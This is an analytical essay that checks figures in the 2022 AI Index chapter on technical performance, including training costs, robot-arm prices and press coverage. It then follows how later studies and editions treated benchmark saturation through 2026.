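According to the chapter, the lowest cost of training a "high-performing" image classifier on ImageNet fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021. The text gives the drop as a factor of 223, but the two prices differ by a factor of 242. A factor of 223 would fit a 2021 price of $4.99.

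The earlier prices come from DAWNBench, a Stanford benchmark that recorded the time and cost of training. It stopped after March 2020, and Deepak Narayanan, one of the chapter's contributors, then collected costs for the latest MLPerf entries by hand. The appendix doesn't include his pricing method or show whether it matched DAWNBench's, so part of the later change in prices could come from the switch between sources.

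Most of the fall happened in the first year. The highlights put the drop since 2018 at 63.6%, which implies a 2018 price of about $12.60:

$4.59 / (1 − 0.636) ≈ $12.60

The price therefore fell by a factor of 88 between 2017 and 2018, but by a factor of less than three over the next three years. Chips don't become 88 times cheaper to use in a year, so much of the early drop probably came from teams starting to compete on cost by improving their software and choosing cheaper hardware. The later fall, about 29% a year, is a better guide to how quickly training was getting cheaper by 2021.

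The highlights also claim that training became cheaper and faster in recommendation, object detection and language processing. The chapter gives training times for all three, but its only cost chart is for ImageNet.

The $4.59 in the chart is also the cost of reaching 93% accuracy, which is well below the state of the art. This must be top-5 accuracy, because no system had reached 93% on the top-1 measure. A Google system passed 93% in the 2014 ImageNet competition. A system at 93% made about seven times as many errors as the best one in 2021 and scored slightly below the human baseline.

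The lower price is for repeating a result that researchers already knew how to get, which is useful to a student or small company that needs an ordinary image classifier. But it covers only one successful run, and a team trying to set a record also has to pay for failed experiments, staff and often new data. The chapter gives no cost for any of its record systems. According to the introduction to its hardware section, better performance often comes from larger models and more data, which take longer to train if nothing else changes. Setting a new record can therefore become more expensive even as the cost of repeating old results falls. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence is everywhere now. This report shows how we got here* repeated the fall from over $1,000 to under $5 without making this distinction.

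The fastest runs may cost little, but few laboratories can get enough connected chips at once to do them. The top systems use an average of 1,785 chips, and running that many for 13.8 seconds takes less than seven chip-hours. The chapter charts the lowest cost and the shortest time separately, so the $4.59 run and the 13.8-second run may not be the same one.

### What professors paid for robot arms

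The AI Index staff surveyed 509 robotics professors at 67 universities about robot arm prices between December 2021 and February 2022. They received 101 responses from 43 universities, with details of 117 purchases made from 2016 to 2022. The median price fell 46.2%, from $42,000 in 2017 to $22,600 in 2021. Stanford HAI concluded that robotics research had become "more accessible and affordable".

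The yearly samples were small, averaging about 17 purchases (117 over seven calendar years), and the chapter doesn't give the actual yearly numbers. With 17 purchases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the fifth-cheapest arm to the fifth most expensive. Prices varied widely, with some high outliers, so that interval could cover tens of thousands of dollars. The chart of individual prices also slopes downward, which is somewhat reassuring, but it shows the same purchases.

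Even an exact median would reflect only what professors paid, and they may have bought different arms in 2021 than in 2017. If more of them chose small, light models, the median would fall even if no manufacturer had cut a price. Measuring whether robot arms had become cheaper would require a price index that tracks the same models over time or adjusts for differences in reach, strength and precision. But if the new cheap arms were good enough for research, the work did become more affordable, so the staff's conclusion about access could hold without any price cuts.

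In a footnote, the staff warned that researchers may pay less than the retail price because of academic discounts. If the percentage discount stayed the same, retail prices fell by the same percentage, but if manufacturers gave universities larger discounts over time, other buyers saw a smaller fall.

Of the professors who answered the survey, 67% used deep learning in their research and 46% used reinforcement learning. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be nine or ten percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because professors who work with AI may have been more willing to answer a survey from the AI Index.

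The first published prices were wrong. According to the same footnote, the staff corrected both price charts after they noticed "a data filtering issue". Stanford HAI also added a note to its announcement that an earlier version had contained incorrect data on robot arms. Neither notice gives the original prices or the size of the error. AIhub's *2022 artificial intelligence index report published* (2022), dated 18 March, has the corrected figures, so the staff seem to have fixed the mistake within two days of the release, unless AIhub updated its page later.

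An article by Robotics 24/7 quotes the report as finding that the median price had "decreased fourfold in the past six years", from $42,000 to $22,600. A fourfold fall from $42,000 would end at $10,500, so the wording may come from the report's first version, with the corrected prices put in afterwards. If so, the report originally claimed a fall of about 75%, and the correction made the fall much smaller.

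## How was the chapter received, and how has it aged?

In March 2022, the chapter's price figures got more attention than its benchmark scores. Stanford HAI's announcement cited three figures from the chapter: the drops in the cost of training an image classifier, in training time, and in the price of robot arms. It also said that large language models were "excelling on technical benchmarks", but mainly to introduce a warning about toxic text, which came from a different chapter. Stanford HAI's *The State of AI in 9 Charts* (2022), published the same day, included only the robot-arm prices from this chapter.

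VentureBeat, Popular Science and Tech Brew covered the report over the next few weeks. Tech Brew's article was titled *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021*. The table shows which of the chapter's findings each outlet repeated.

| Finding | Stanford HAI (announcement) | VentureBeat | Popular Science | Tech Brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cheaper and faster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
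| Robot arms cheaper | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Records rely on extra data | No | Yes | In passing | No |
| How AI compares with people | No | No | Yes | No |
| Benchmarks near their limits | No | No | No | No |

Popular Science gave the fullest account of the benchmarks. It reported that AI beat people at basic reading comprehension but not at harder language tasks, which matches the chapter's highlight. But it wrote that language processing was "slowly making progress", whereas Stanford HAI had called for harder tests because SuperGLUE scores had risen so fast. Tech Brew interviewed Ray Perrault, the Index's co-director, but quoted him only on investment.

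No outlet reported checking a number against its source. VentureBeat came closest to questioning one when it compared the falling training costs with an estimate that DeepMind had spent $35 million training a system to play chess, shogi and Go. The comparison gives context but doesn't test the reported cost of training an image classifier. VentureBeat also repeated the nine-of-ten claim about extra training data and called such data "difficult-to-obtain", a description that Stanford HAI didn't use and that isn't always true.

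VentureBeat reported a 96.3% improvement in training time, while the figure in the announcement was 94.4%. The higher figure fits the chapter's own training times.

The reporter may have calculated this or copied it from an earlier version of the report. News outlets published two versions of the same statistic, and nobody pointed out the difference.

### A survey of 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), first released in March of that year, also provided evidence on saturation. Its final version analysed 3,765 benchmarks for 947 vision and language tasks, using data from Papers with Code, compared with about forty benchmarks in the chapter.

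Their definitions are also more careful. They use "saturation/stagnation" for a record that rises and then stops rising for a long time, and they give three possible causes. The scores may have reached the test's ceiling, which they call saturation. Methods may have stopped improving, or researchers may have lost interest in the test. The chapter mostly ignores loss of interest, which could explain some of its flat lines. For example, nobody set a record on LibriSpeech's cleaner recordings in 2021, perhaps because few teams tried.

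To see how common each pattern was, the researchers used a neural network to sort record curves by shape. They included only curves with at least five results over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. Of these, 460 (43%) looked like continuous growth, and 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened. The other 241 (22%) stayed flat before a late jump, so a few slow years don't necessarily mean that progress on a benchmark has ended.

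The 35% isn't a saturation rate, though. Ott and colleagues had no reliable ceilings for most tests, so they judged each curve against the best result anyone had reported. They measured single steps in the same way:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result)

The last step scores 0.2 whether a test's records run 20%, 40% and 45% or 70%, 90% and 95%, although only the second test is near its maximum. The study is therefore strong evidence that flat curves were common, but weaker evidence about what caused them.

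It also shows that the chapter's benchmarks were unusual. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The AI Index needs several years of results to draw a chart, so about half of these benchmarks could never have appeared in it.

Ott and colleagues also estimated how many records Papers with Code was missing. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. In a sample of 365 of the citing papers, 14 reported a new record, which suggests about 291 such papers in total. Papers with Code had 95, about a third. Because the sample contained only 14 record papers, the true share could plausibly be between a fifth and a half. Coverage was probably better for famous tests like ImageNet than for randomly chosen ones, and the researchers cite another analysis that found the omitted work to be mostly low-impact. Still, the chapter's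 staff used Papers with Code to check their results, so they may have missed some higher scores.

### Saturation becomes the headline

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023), the chapter in the next year's AI Index, listed "Performance saturation on traditional benchmarks" first among its findings and added that benchmarks were reaching saturation faster.

Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, explained the finding in Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). The team analysed over 50 benchmarks and published a little over 20. Most showed minimal progress in 2022, and the team left some out for that reason. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.1 percentage points from about 91% in 2021. Parli concluded that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made".

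This may be right for ImageNet, given its wrong labels, but a small yearly gain doesn't establish it. Parli's other example suggests the opposite. The best score on Visual Question Answering (VQA) rose from 79.78% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2022, passing the human baseline, so some tests still had room for improvement and systems were improving on them.

Leaving out flat benchmarks makes progress look faster than it was. If 30 of 50 tests gain nothing in a year and the other 20 gain five points each, the average gain is two points, but someone who sees only the 20 would put it at five. The 2023 edition partly made up for this by reporting the lack of progress in its headline. Leaving out a flat test can hide either a success, if scores have leveled off at 99%, or something AI still can't do, if they have leveled off at 45%. Parli didn't name the tests the team had dropped, so her account doesn't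 show which kind of omission was more common.

She pointed out that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers and was hard to interact with, and that most benchmarks measured progress towards a single goal. She recommended a broader set of tests called HELM, from Stanford's own Center for Research on Foundation Models, which covers fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness as well as accuracy. Users could then see whether a more accurate system was also more toxic, which a chart of accuracy records can't show, but the accuracy scores within HELM could still saturate.

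### What replaced the old tests

The AI Index has stopped following most of the tests on which AI still trailed people in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) still had a section on Visual Commonsense Reasoning, where the gap had been 13 points. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) has no section on that test or on aNLI, ReClor or Celeb-DF.

The 2026 chapter's summary chart still includes VQA, along with ImageNet, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0. The chart gives each score as a percentage of the human baseline, which makes different tests easy to compare but doesn't show the highest possible score on each. With the baselines from 2021, a perfect top-5 score on ImageNet would appear at 105% and a perfect score on VQA at 124%. A line just above 100% can therefore represent a test with little room left for improvement or one where scores could still rise substantially.

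The newer tests are much harder, but systems have improved on them quickly. Researchers introduced MMMU (questions from many disciplines that combine text and images) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) in 2023. By 2024 the best scores had risen by 18.8 percentage points on MMMU and 48.9 on GPQA, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025). On Humanity's Last Exam, built to be hard for AI, scores rose by 30 points in 2025. The 2026 edition warns that tests meant to last for years now saturate "in months".

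Its comparisons with people need some care. On OSWorld, where AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, Stanford HAI reported a best score of 66.3% in 2025 against a human baseline of 72.35%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first used the same 66.3% but later revised it to 72.6%, which would put AI level with people by the end of that year. On Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, the best score was 66% and the human baseline 74.4%. But the chart includes none of the leading companies' newest models, and the runner-up, only 0.2 points behind, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The gap with people may exist only because nobody had submitted the newer models.

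Some gaps were too large to explain this way. In early 2026 the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people, and robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

The 2022 AI Index took its scores mostly from research papers. The 2026 AI Index also used company blog posts and product releases. It "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", but notes that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported.

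The 2026 edition also treats faulty questions as a major problem, with a headline figure of "error rates up to 42%" on widely used tests. Its chart labels this measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If it means that here, the 42% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, covers only those 50 questions, and the error rate for the whole test could be far lower.

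### Measuring saturation in 2026

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level seen so far. They call it stagnated when the models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level.

Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

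SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the expected random error in the gap between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with this error and near 0 when the gap is large. The researchers set m to the square root of the number of questions, because otherwise a few very large tests would have very small errors and dominate the results.

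The index depends heavily on the choice of m. For a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, the index is 0.78 with m = 100, which counts as high saturation, but almost zero with m = 10,000. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed.

Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14. The ranking of the benchmarks deserves more trust than the count of 29. The index also doesn't measure how much room for improvement is left, so a benchmark with five models all scoring around 45% would get a high value. They acknowledge that this is stagnation rather than saturation, and that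 the data rarely allow the two to be clearly distinguished.

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. When many properties were analyzed together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size comes partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to rule out a benefit.

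Nobody could calculate this index from the 2022 chapter's charts, because they show only the best score for each year.

### FrontierMath fills up

FrontierMath is a recent example of how fast a hard benchmark can saturate. It has 350 original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing for partial progress. The usual score leaves out the 50 hardest problems.

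When forecasters answered a survey about AI progress in 2025, the best score was 2%, according to a later review by Epoch AI. By the end of that year it was 40.7%, close to the median forecast of 40%. Progress then sped up, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The share of unsolved problems fell nearly tenfold in about nine months, from 59% to 6%. On ImageNet, the error rate took nine years to fall from four in ten to one in ten.

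This looks like the good kind of saturation, where scores approach the maximum because systems have mastered what the test measures. Todd had expected a bigger gap between AI's performance on problems with known answers and on new mathematics, but by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems.

A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for measuring further progress. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI model fails half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of METR's tasks, so there were too few hard ones left to narrow the range.

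### What happened to Papers with Code

The 2022 chapter has become harder to check since Meta shut down Papers with Code, which it owned, in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026). The old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the leaderboards are gone. CodeSOTA runs a competing site, so it is not a neutral source, but Coursera gives the same date and confirms that the data is still publicly available.

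In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a new site under the old name, PapersWithCode. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counted about 3,000 results after the first week. He started with models that work with Hugging Face's own software, so the site isn't yet much help for checking records from 2021.

The frozen archive is a better source. Ott and colleagues also published their cleaned-up copy of the vision and language results, made from an export dated 30 July 2022, only four months after the chapter came out. Their paper gives both mid-2021 and mid-2022 as the end of the data, so anyone using the copy would first need to check that it includes records from late 2021. Neither copy includes results that Papers with Code never listed.
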